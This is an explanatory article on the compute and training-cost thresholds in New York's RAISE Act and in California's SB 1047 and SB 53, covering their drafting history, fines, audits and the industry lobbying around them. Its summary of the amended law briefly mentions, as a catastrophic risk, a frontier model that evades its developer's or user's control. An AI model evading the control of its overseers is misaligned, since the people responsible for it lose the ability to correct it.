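# Compute and training-cost thresholds in New York's RAISE Act and other US state bills

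## What were these bills trying to regulate, and what is a compute threshold?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It is one of a few US state laws and bills on "frontier models". Each defines the term differently, but it roughly means the largest general-purpose systems of the day. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The drafters all needed a way to tell a frontier model from the thousands of ordinary ones. Most of them used a compute threshold, which is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, and set it at 10^26 operations.

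New York's law has two versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. It combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million cost test. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one or on its outputs. An amended version, which became law in March 2026, dropped the cost test and the distillation rule before either took effect. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the 10^26 threshold and a test of company revenue.

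### The harms in view

The RAISE Act is aimed at disasters. The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines a "critical harm" as a disaster that kills or seriously injures 100 or more people, or does $1 billion or more in damage, and that a large developer's frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead. It lowers the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people and adds the case of a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

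*State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the consulting firm MultiState, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as narrow, focused on frontier models and the most severe harms. Other laws cover biased hiring software and deepfakes. Laws this narrow need a way to exclude most AI models, because almost none could plausibly contribute to harms that severe.

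### Training, operations and the size of 10^26

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. A computer runs a great deal of data, usually text, through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's output. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication is one operation, and most operations in AI training today use numbers with a fractional part, which engineers call floating-point numbers. An operation on these numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

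*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. People often mistake this total for a speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which is a measure of chip speed. The report is otherwise one of the fuller comparisons of the state bills.

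Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that many companies have used for AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 530,000 weeks, or a little over 10,000 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about a year. They would actually take longer, since chips in a real training run never sustain their rated speed, though newer chips are several times faster.

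Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the field, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Its estimate for the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models is 3.8 × 10^25. The first model that Epoch put above the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. When the New York bill appeared the next month, Grok-3 was the only publicly known model above the threshold.

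These are outsiders' estimates, and some of them are rough. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models whose compute Epoch knows, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. One Epoch table lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, while CSIS reports that by May 2026 Epoch was counting it above. The developer knows the real number and bears the legal duty, but a member of the public often cannot work out whether a given model is covered.

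People can also disagree about which training counts toward the total. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of general data (pre-training) and then refine it (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They noted in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, and that downstream firms repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. The signed text had no rule on this, but the amended law includes the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer applies.

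### Why legislators count arithmetic

A legislature that wants a safety plan in place before a model is released needs to know early which developers must write one. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon would measure that danger directly, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so to budget for chips. The figure is known once training ends, before anyone outside the company has used the model.

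Researchers link compute to capability through scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower error also tend to do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer could tune a model to score badly on a particular test without losing much of real value, but using less compute with the same design and training method produces a weaker model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or data.

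Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They conclude that a threshold should be a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which should then be used to decide what precautions a model needs. The New York texts mostly fit that advice, since exceeding the threshold brings duties to plan, assess and report.

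Events since 2024 have made training compute look like a cruder proxy. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025 to general disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-5, released that summer, broke from the earlier pattern of growth, under which its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations. Developers had found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them do more computing each time they answer a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the threshold rules and finds that all of them base their duties on training compute alone, so none counts this computing done after training. It also lists ways to get frontier capabilities from a model that stays under a threshold,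 such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continues, a threshold set at the frontier will equal only a tenth of frontier training compute about seventeen months later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses a different method, projects 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.

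The public count has lagged behind such forecasts. CSIS found only three models above the threshold in Epoch AI's data in May 2026. The gap is hard to interpret. Training runs may have grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, but companies have also become secretive, and Epoch has no compute estimate for several leading models. Epoch reports that the largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That model dates from 2025 and is very probably no longer the largest.

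### Where the figure came from

A threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the federal government on how they were training their most powerful models, how they were protecting them from theft, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them do harm. The Secretary was also to define the technical conditions under which a model had to be reported. Until then, the requirement would apply to any model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

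So the figure began as a stopgap in a reporting rule, and the section that sets it gives no reason for choosing it. California legislators still adopted it in 2024 for SB 1047, a stricter bill that added a training-cost threshold of $100 million and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. President Donald Trump revoked the federal order on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Two months later, the New York bill used the same number and almost the same wording about integer or floating-point operations, but it left out the lower threshold for biological models. The European Union's AI Act, which dates from the same period, set the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25, ten times lower.

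### What a developer above the line has to do

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that, after the fight over SB 1047, bills in California, New York and Michigan moved away from liability and towards transparency. New York's signed text would have required a large developer to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model, publish a redacted copy, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them. It would also have banned deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law keeps this outline but lightens the requirements. It calls the published document a "frontier AI framework", keeps the 72-hour limit, removes the ban on deploying an unreasonably risky model, and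 lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

### Which models, and which companies

Every bill of this kind has to specify which models and which companies it covers. Summaries tend to treat these as one test, but they are separate and can give different results.

The signed text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one that a developer distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. A "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for its frontier models. The amended law uses only the compute threshold to separate frontier models from other general-purpose models. Its financial test applies only to companies, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above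 $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in sales trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the amended law, the model is a frontier model and the start-up is a "frontier developer", so it has to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Because it is not a large frontier developer, it does not have to publish a framework and is not subject to the attorney general's civil penalties. The law does not apply to a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue that trains only small forecasting models.

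### Dates and versions

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Legislators introduce the RAISE Act |
| June 2025 | The legislature passes it as S6953-B/A6453-B |
| December 19, 2025 | Governor Hochul signs it |
| March 2026 | The replacement text, A9449/S8828, becomes law |
| January 1, 2027 | The amended law comes into force |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and an amended version replaced it in March. This is an established practice in New York called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the promise that the legislature will later pass changes the two sides have agreed on. The amended law repeals the whole article that the signed text would have added to the state's business law and replaces it with a new one under the same name and number.

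This makes the RAISE Act unusually easy to misdescribe. Articles from 2025 that give the $100 million test as the law's scope described the bill correctly at the time, but they do not describe the law that takes effect in 2027. The printed text of S6953-B is dated March 27, 2025 on its first page, although it is a later, amended print, and it does not mention the repeal. CSIS distinguishes the earlier and final New York tests correctly but says California's SB 53 applies from January 2027, which is New York's date. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Center Forward (2026) notes. A writer's terms usually show which New York text they used. "Large developer", "safety and security protocol" and a $30 million penalty come from the signed text, while "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework" and $500 million in revenue come from the amended law.

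## Why add a cost in dollars to a limit already set in operations?

New York's cost test came from California. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, added a $100 million condition to that bill in June 2024. The bill already had the threshold of 10^26 operations and had passed the California Senate 32 to 1. Wiener wanted to calm fears that it would cover startups, and a year later the sponsors of the RAISE Act gave much the same reason.

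### How the condition got into SB 1047

The version that passed the California Senate had no dollar figure in its definition of a "covered model", the bill's term for the models it regulated. It covered any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and any model its developer could expect to be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Under the second test, a developer who matched that performance with a fifth of the operations would still have had to comply.

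Wiener announced at a town hall that the bill would now apply only to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost at least $100 million to train, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said. "I want this to be light touch." Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored the bill, told the same audience that it was aimed at a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Opponents by then included the trade association TechNet, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and the AI Alliance, an open-source group backed by Meta and IBM.

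The bill as amended on June 5, 2024 included the cost condition but no longer included the capability clause. It based the cost of computing on average cloud prices and adjusted the $100 million threshold for inflation starting in 2026.

The dollar figure quickly became the bill's main defense. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, says the requirements "are not onerous" and gives as its first reason that they apply only to models costing over $100 million in computing power. A supporters' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, also used the figure to reassure startups. The figure suited this purpose because hardly anyone can picture 10^26 operations, but the owner of a ten-person company knows it has not spent $100 million training a model.

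By August the drafters had also added a dollar cost to the operations limit for companies that fine-tune someone else's covered model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the result counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

### What the word "and" does

Suppose a model takes C operations to train, at p dollars per operation. SB 1047 covered it only if C was above 10^26 and C × p was above $100 million. The cost condition is the same as C > $100 million ÷ p, which is another limit on the number of operations. Joining the conditions with "and" means a model has to exceed the higher limit, while with "or", the word Illinois's SB 3444 later used, exceeding the lower one is enough.

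The two limits are equal when 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. In 2024 the real price was close to that. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had made a rough estimate of $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. The table applies both prices, and a hypothetical lower one, to the two ways of writing the rule.

| Price of 10^26 operations | Operations needed with "and" | Operations needed with "or" |
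|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $25 million (hypothetical) | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

A model must exceed both limits to be covered, so the cost condition can only exclude models. If 10^26 operations cost $110 million, it excludes none, because every model above the operations limit also costs more than $100 million. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, a model needs more operations than that to be covered, and the number rises as computing gets cheaper.

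As hardware improves, a fixed operation count covers cheaper and cheaper training runs. If it stays in force long enough, it will eventually cover companies the legislature did not have in mind. A dollar floor prevents this without new legislation. Whether this is a merit depends on what one thinks the law is for, but it is the best argument for a floor for people who worry mainly about burdening small firms.

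Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely and supported the bill, was dismayed by the same mechanism. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." The models the law doesn't cover get stronger because $100 million buys more operations each year and better training methods get more capability out of each operation. The old capability clause would have covered some of these models, but the bill no longer included it.

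Even so, Mowshowitz did not expect the added cost condition to matter much in practice. He thought the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, so anyone spending that amount in 2026 would be behind them. The bill also still had a "limited duty exemption", which freed developers from most duties if they gave reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capabilities. A company whose model was well behind the frontier could have used that exemption, so the cost condition mostly saved it some paperwork.

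The Assembly committee's June amendments removed that second reassurance by abolishing the exemption, partly because it required developers to judge a model before they had trained it. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train but was clearly behind the frontier could no longer opt out on the ground that the model was harmless. The cost condition was now the main remaining way to exclude such a model, so it mattered more than it had when Wiener announced it.

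The committee also gave a new state agency the power to revise the compute threshold from 2027, but not the dollar figure. The committee's staff thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and the threshold would then have to come down. They also saw that if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

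A bigger problem, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not mention, was that at 2024 prices the agency could not broaden the law by lowering the compute threshold. It could only narrow the law by raising it. At Clark's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore have brought in no new models, because all of the smaller ones would still have failed the cost condition.

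### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he described the key question as whether to regulate based on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on the system's actual risks. He warned that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic functions, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive.

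Wiener's amendment could not have addressed either complaint, because a dollar floor excludes more of the smaller models and ignores how people use the large ones. Newsom's message does not mention startups, perhaps because the amendment had settled that worry or because he never shared it.

The complaint about small models is reasonable, but Newsom's message does not propose another way to decide which developers must act before their models exist. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He objected to a rule that lacked what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

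### What New York's sponsors said

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act six months after the veto of SB 1047. The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* reports that they designed it to avoid that bill's missteps. They left out mandatory shutdown switches, for example, but kept the $100 million cost threshold.

Bores explained the figure in spring 2025 on Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in an interview titled *The RAISE Act*. He recalled the objection that earlier regulation would have involved many startups and smaller companies, and said the sponsors "chose that $100,000,000 threshold intentionally". He estimated that the number of companies above it was in the single digits, or possibly just into double digits.

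This answer concerned the aggregate spending test, the $100 million total in the definition of a large developer. The bill also used $100 million as the cost test for a single model. Bores gave no separate reason for that test, and neither did Gounardes in the press release on the bill's passage in the State Senate. Bores described the definition as "similar to what was in California" and similar to President Biden's executive order, which had no spending condition.

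The most likely explanation is that the sponsors copied the cost test from California's SB 1047, an inference that the wording supports. SB 1047 had the developer reasonably assess the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The bill that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 used nearly the same words, but specified American prices. Bores also told Labenz about copying a California rule exactly for an earlier bill on who owns inventions that employees make in their own time. The technology industry had supported that bill because companies dislike having to follow different rules in different states.

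New York kept the "and" too, and it was easy to misread. Labenz had studied the bill closely before the interview but still took a frontier model to be one trained with 10^26 operations *or* at a cost of $100 million, and Bores had to explain that it needed both. (Bores in turn kept saying "10^26 parameters", which would be a different and much larger kind of model. The bill counts operations.)

The sponsors relied on the dollar figure in public, as Wiener's allies had. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, says that the law applies only to companies that have spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models, and promises safety standards "without stifling innovation". The press release does not mention 10^26. In the Assembly debate, a member asked Bores whether a company could be liable for sorting a list of names in an Excel spreadsheet.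 Bores said it could not, for several reasons, including that nobody had spent $100 million training Excel.

Bores also gave competitive pressure as a reason for looking at money. The bill was meant for companies that might skip a safety test because they were two months behind a competitor or were thinking about quarterly profits. Bores said academic researchers do not face that pressure, and the bill exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. On this view, heavy spending suggests that a company faces competitive pressure and that it can afford to write a safety plan.

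The point about affordability seems right for most companies. A developer that can find $100 million for computing can pay a few people to write and maintain a safety protocol, and Mowshowitz dismissed the idea that such a company was too small to comply. But a young company might raise $150 million, spend most of it on one training run and have no income yet, and the cost test would treat it the same as Google.

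The first version of the RAISE Act also used the cost figure to set fines. The maximum was 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15% for later violations, so each large developer had to report its total to the attorney general every year. For a developer that had spent exactly $100 million, the maximum first fine would have been $5 million. In June 2024, SB 1047 similarly set maximums of 10% and 30% of a model's development cost, excluding labor. A legislature that wants fines to grow with the size of the project needs some measure of cost anyway, although the version Hochul signed set fixed maximums instead.

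### Is the operation count a bad proxy?

Two days before the bill passed the State Senate, the AI Alliance sent legislative leaders a letter opposing it. AI Alliance (2025) called the operation count arbitrary and "a bad proxy for actual risk". It argued that developers need less computing over time to build a model of a given power, and that small, efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. It concluded that the bill was "obsolete before it is even voted on".

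The dollar figure is somewhat arbitrary, but so is a speed limit, and that alone is not much of an objection because the legislature had to choose some number. Bores made much the same point in the Assembly debate about another number in the bill, the 100 deaths or serious injuries that count as a "critical harm".

The argument about efficiency is better. If a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2027 can do what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do in 2025, a law that covered the older model on grounds of danger ought to cover the newer one too. Defenders of thresholds can reply that the largest developers also benefit from better methods. With the same methods, a company using 10^26 operations should usually get a more capable model than one using 10^25. So a count of operations is still a fair guide to where a dangerous new ability will first appear, but a poor guide to where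 it will be two years later, when many more developers can reproduce it cheaply.

An efficient model can escape a limit of 10^26 operations by using fewer of them. The cost test, which the AI Alliance did not mention, would have made this problem worse, because a model could use more than 10^26 operations and still escape if computing had become cheap enough. A dollar figure is also no closer to a measure of danger than an operation count, since both measure what went into the model rather than what it can do.

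Legislators also tried other ways to deal with efficient models. California's capability clause was the most direct attempt, but it lasted only until June 2024. The power to lower the compute threshold would have achieved nothing at 2024 prices, as explained above, and New York's bill as introduced gave no agency that power. New York instead had the distillation rule, which Bores said was largely a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek. A developer who cheaply built a highly capable model without distilling a frontier model would have had no duties under the act.

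### Would it have hurt startups?

The most prominent claim against the RAISE Act was about small companies. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz, who had written a long analysis of the bill, replied that "exactly zero" of the 9,000 would have to do anything.

Mowshowitz was essentially right about who had legal duties. A typical startup built its product on somebody else's model and spent far less than $100 million on training.

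A few startups raise enormous sums. Bores expected the bill to apply almost entirely to public companies, "with some extremely well funded exceptions". The bill as introduced also put lighter duties on a company that was not yet a large developer but planned to train a model that would make it one. The company would have had to write and publish a shorter safety protocol before training began. So a startup could have come under the act, but only if it planned to spend more than almost any startup can afford.

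Clark also raised concerns about smaller companies, which The Decoder reports Gounardes rejected because the bill was aimed only at the largest players. That answers the claim that startups would have had to comply, but the AI Alliance argued that the act could hurt startups even if it didn't apply to them. Many startups build on models that large companies release for anyone to download and modify, and they would lose those models if the act made the large companies nervous about releasing them. No cost test can prevent this, because the companies that would stop releasing models have spent well over $100 million.

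Labenz raised a version of this problem with Bores, citing Behemoth, a very large Llama model that Meta was then expected to release. Bores replied that the bill was "agnostic" between open and closed models and left each developer to judge the risks of how it released them. Under the signed text, harm that somebody else caused with a model also did not count against its developer unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The AI Alliance had already dismissed that kind of protection as untested, and it was never tested because New York replaced the text before it took effect. But the letter did not name a company that planned to withhold a model, so the predicted loss of open models had little evidence behind it.

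In *What counts as an AI startup*, published by the investment firm a16z, Guido Appenzeller called fixed thresholds a "time bomb" because a threshold that exempts startups today may cover them later. This is clearly true of a limit set only in operations. Adding a dollar floor delays the problem, but the floor will stop protecting young companies if $100 million becomes an ordinary training budget for them. The inflation adjustment in SB 1047 would have helped only a little, since consumer prices rise much more slowly than AI budgets have, and New York's bill as introduced had no such adjustment.

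The firm also thought companies would get around a cost test by outsourcing some of their training. a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue based thresholds* adds that the cost is hard to work out when several parties train a model in stages, and proposes thresholds based on revenue instead. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the compute threshold in SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, and added a test of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

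## How did the RAISE Act's tests change before the legislature passed it?

The sponsors of the RAISE Act rewrote it twice between its introduction in March 2025 and the final votes on June 12. They never changed the main test, under which a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million was a frontier model. The original bill also used a developer's costs to set fines and gave some companies duties before they began training, but the sponsors removed both provisions before the final votes. They also moved a $5 million figure from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a distilled frontier model.

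### The three versions

A New York bill often has a copy in each house, and each copy's number gains a letter when its sponsor amends it. Bores's Assembly copy was A6453, and Gounardes's Senate copy was S6953. Open States, a website that tracks state legislation, gives the dates in *A 6453* (2025) and *S 6953* (2025). The Assembly printed its version A on May 16, and the Senate printed its version A on June 3. Both houses printed version B on June 9, three days before they voted.

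The table compares the Senate's three texts. The original Assembly bill, also on the New York State Senate's website, contains the same tests, cost report and penalties as the original Senate bill.

| | Original (March 27) | Version A (June 3) | Version B (June 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same | Same |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered at any cost | Covered at any cost | Covered if it cost over $5 million |
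| Large developer | Has a frontier model that cost over $5 million, and has spent over $100 million on frontier models in total | Same | Has a frontier model, and has spent over $100 million on frontier models in total |
| Computing that counts toward cost | Used "in training a model" | Same | Used in "the final training run" |
| Prices | Average US cloud prices | Average published US cloud prices | Same as version A |
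| Yearly cost report to the attorney general | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty before training, for a company about to become a large developer | Write a safety protocol, publish it and send it to the state | Write it and send it to the state | None |
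| Ban on contracts that waive or shift liability under the act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited to models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No | Yes | Yes |

### What the $5 million figure did

The original definition of a large developer set two cost thresholds, $5 million for a single model and $100 million for all of a company's frontier models together. Both were redundant for a company whose model met the main test for a frontier model, because that test already required the model to cost more than $100 million.

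The $5 million figure could therefore matter only to a company whose frontier models were all distilled, since the original bill covered distilled models regardless of cost. Even then, it excluded almost no one. A company was exempt because of the $5 million condition alone only if it had spent over $100 million on distilled models but no more than $5 million on any one of them, which would require at least 21 models.

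The $5 million figure also didn't exempt cheap models made by a company that was already a large developer. If a company spent $300 million on a frontier model and then $50,000 distilling it into a smaller model of similar ability, the smaller model was a frontier model too, and the company needed a safety protocol before releasing it. Version B moved the $5 million figure into the definition of a distilled frontier model, so a $50,000 model no longer counted.

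The older wording was easy to misread. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* quoted version B, and a reader who had found version A on the Senate's website asked where the $5 million floor for distilled models came from. The reader thought the floor mattered in cases like a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models, at least one of which cost $5 million, and also had an intern distill Meta's Behemoth for a couple of hundred dollars.

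That fund would not have been a large developer under Version A. Both of Version A's financial conditions counted only frontier models, and the fund's specialized models were not frontier models unless one met the main test. The intern's model might have been a frontier model, but the fund had spent only a few hundred dollars on it. The missing floor was a problem for companies like OpenAI and Google, which make many small versions of their large models.

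### Fines that grew with spending

The original bill capped fines at 5% of a developer's total spending on computing for frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for a later one. The total included every frontier model the developer had ever trained, so it could only go up. A developer that had reported spending $400 million would have faced a maximum fine of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. If it then trained another model for $600 million, its total would have reached $1 billion, and the maximums would have risen to $50 million and $150 million.

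Version A, which the New York State Senate printed on June 3, replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. These equal 5% and 15% of $200 million, so the change lowered the maximums for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised them for those that had spent less. A developer that had spent $400 million faced half the old maximum, and one that had spent $1 billion faced a fifth of it. For a developer that had spent barely over $100 million, the maximum for a first violation doubled from about $5 million to $10 million.

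A percentage fine keeps up with the industry, while a fine of $10 million means little to a company that spends billions on computing and will mean less each year. But the New York State Senate's original text let developers assess their own costs and based the fine on the cost "as reported by the large developer", so a low estimate would have reduced the fine. The bill prohibited knowingly false or misleading statements in the documents it required, but it had no rule for a company that filed no report, so it was unclear what the 5% would be a percentage of.

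Fixed maximums made the yearly cost report unnecessary, and version A dropped it. The attorney general lost a regular source of information about spending, but the report was probably less useful than it sounds because only large developers had to file it. A company that wrongly decided it was below $100 million would have sent nothing under either version.

### What the trade groups asked for

Trade groups had objected to the percentages shortly before they were removed. Eight organizations, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the think tank R Street Institute, complained in a May 12 letter that tying fines to compute spending "penalizes the very resources that drive AI research and development" (R Street, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) described the letter as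 part of growing opposition with a month left in the session.

The complaint about fines was a little overstated, because a company that obeyed the act would have paid no fine, however much it spent. Still, each extra $100 million of computing would have added $5 million to the maximum fine for a first violation. The groups also said the bill tied fines to "personnel headcount". That seems to refer to a separate penalty, unrelated to the size of the workforce, under which a company would have paid up to $10,000 to each employee it retaliated against.

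The letter also criticized the bill for regulating developers anywhere in the country, even those with no business ties to New York. Version A addressed this by limiting the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The clause changed little for the largest companies, since they offer their models everywhere. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) predicted that the word "operating" would make the act a de facto national standard.

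The Assembly printed its version A four days after the letter. The two houses' copies of a bill normally match, so the fixed fines and the New York clause probably date from then. The timing is weak evidence that the sponsors were responding to the trade groups. Four days is not long to redraft a bill, and the sponsors may have heard the same complaints earlier or decided on the changes for their own reasons.

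Version A did not satisfy the groups on two other points, outside audits and developers' responsibility for what other people do with their models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had signed the May letter, wrote again on June 3. CCIA (2025) argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine maker. It also objected to the ban on contracts that shifted liability to users. Open-source developers give their software to people they never meet, and their licenses typically make users responsible for the consequences.

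Six days later, version B changed both provisions. Under the earlier texts, harm caused by another person counted against a developer if the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". A capable model makes many things easier, so the worry had some basis. Version B added a test of whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm, which is closer to how people would judge the engine maker.

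The argument about licenses was weaker. The ban applied only to liability for violating the act, so an open-source license could still have disclaimed all other liability. But the earlier texts didn't say whether injured people could sue under the act, and a cautious lawyer might have feared they could. Version B deleted the ban and ruled out private lawsuits under the act.

The changes did not win over the bill's opponents. The AI Alliance's letter, dated June 10, the day after version B came out, criticized the operation count as a proxy for risk. It was the only letter discussed here that objected to the 10^26 threshold. The trade groups objected mostly to what covered companies would have to do, which may be why the main test did not change. Their letters don't ask for a $5 million floor on distilled models or for counting only the cost of the "final training run", which leaves out earlier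 experiments. It is unclear who wanted those two changes.

### Audits and whistleblowers

The original bill and version A required a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act, and then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The trade groups' May letter called the audits a barrier for new companies with few resources. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition S.6953A (Gounardes)/A.6453A (Bores)* (2025) argued that there was no adequate industry of AI auditors yet and no agreement on the standards they should apply.

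The concern about the timetable seems reasonable. The act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, and companies that were already large developers would have had to start hiring auditors then. A later start would have given the audit market time to develop. The sponsors instead removed the audit requirement entirely in version B. The association's memo is dated June 9, the day version B was printed, so it probably came too late to influence the decision.

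New York dropped the bill's requirement for third-party audits, which had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState. MultiState also noted that California's working group on frontier models recommended such audits in its final report, released the same week MultiState was writing about New York's bill.

Version B also dropped the section protecting whistleblowers. Bores told MultiState that New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. That may be right for ordinary employees, but the deleted section also protected corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, and it applied even if the company had broken no law. Some of that protection may have been lost.

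MultiState counted the audits and the whistleblower rules as two of the original bill's four key requirements. The other two, a safety plan and incident reporting, remained. But MultiState didn't count another duty that version B removed.

### The duty before training

The original bill required a shorter safety protocol from companies about to become large developers. This protocol could omit testing procedures, which are hard to describe for a model that doesn't exist yet, but it had to cover matters such as protecting the model from theft. The company also had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general. Version A dropped the publication requirement and required the company to send the copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services instead. Version B removed the whole rule.

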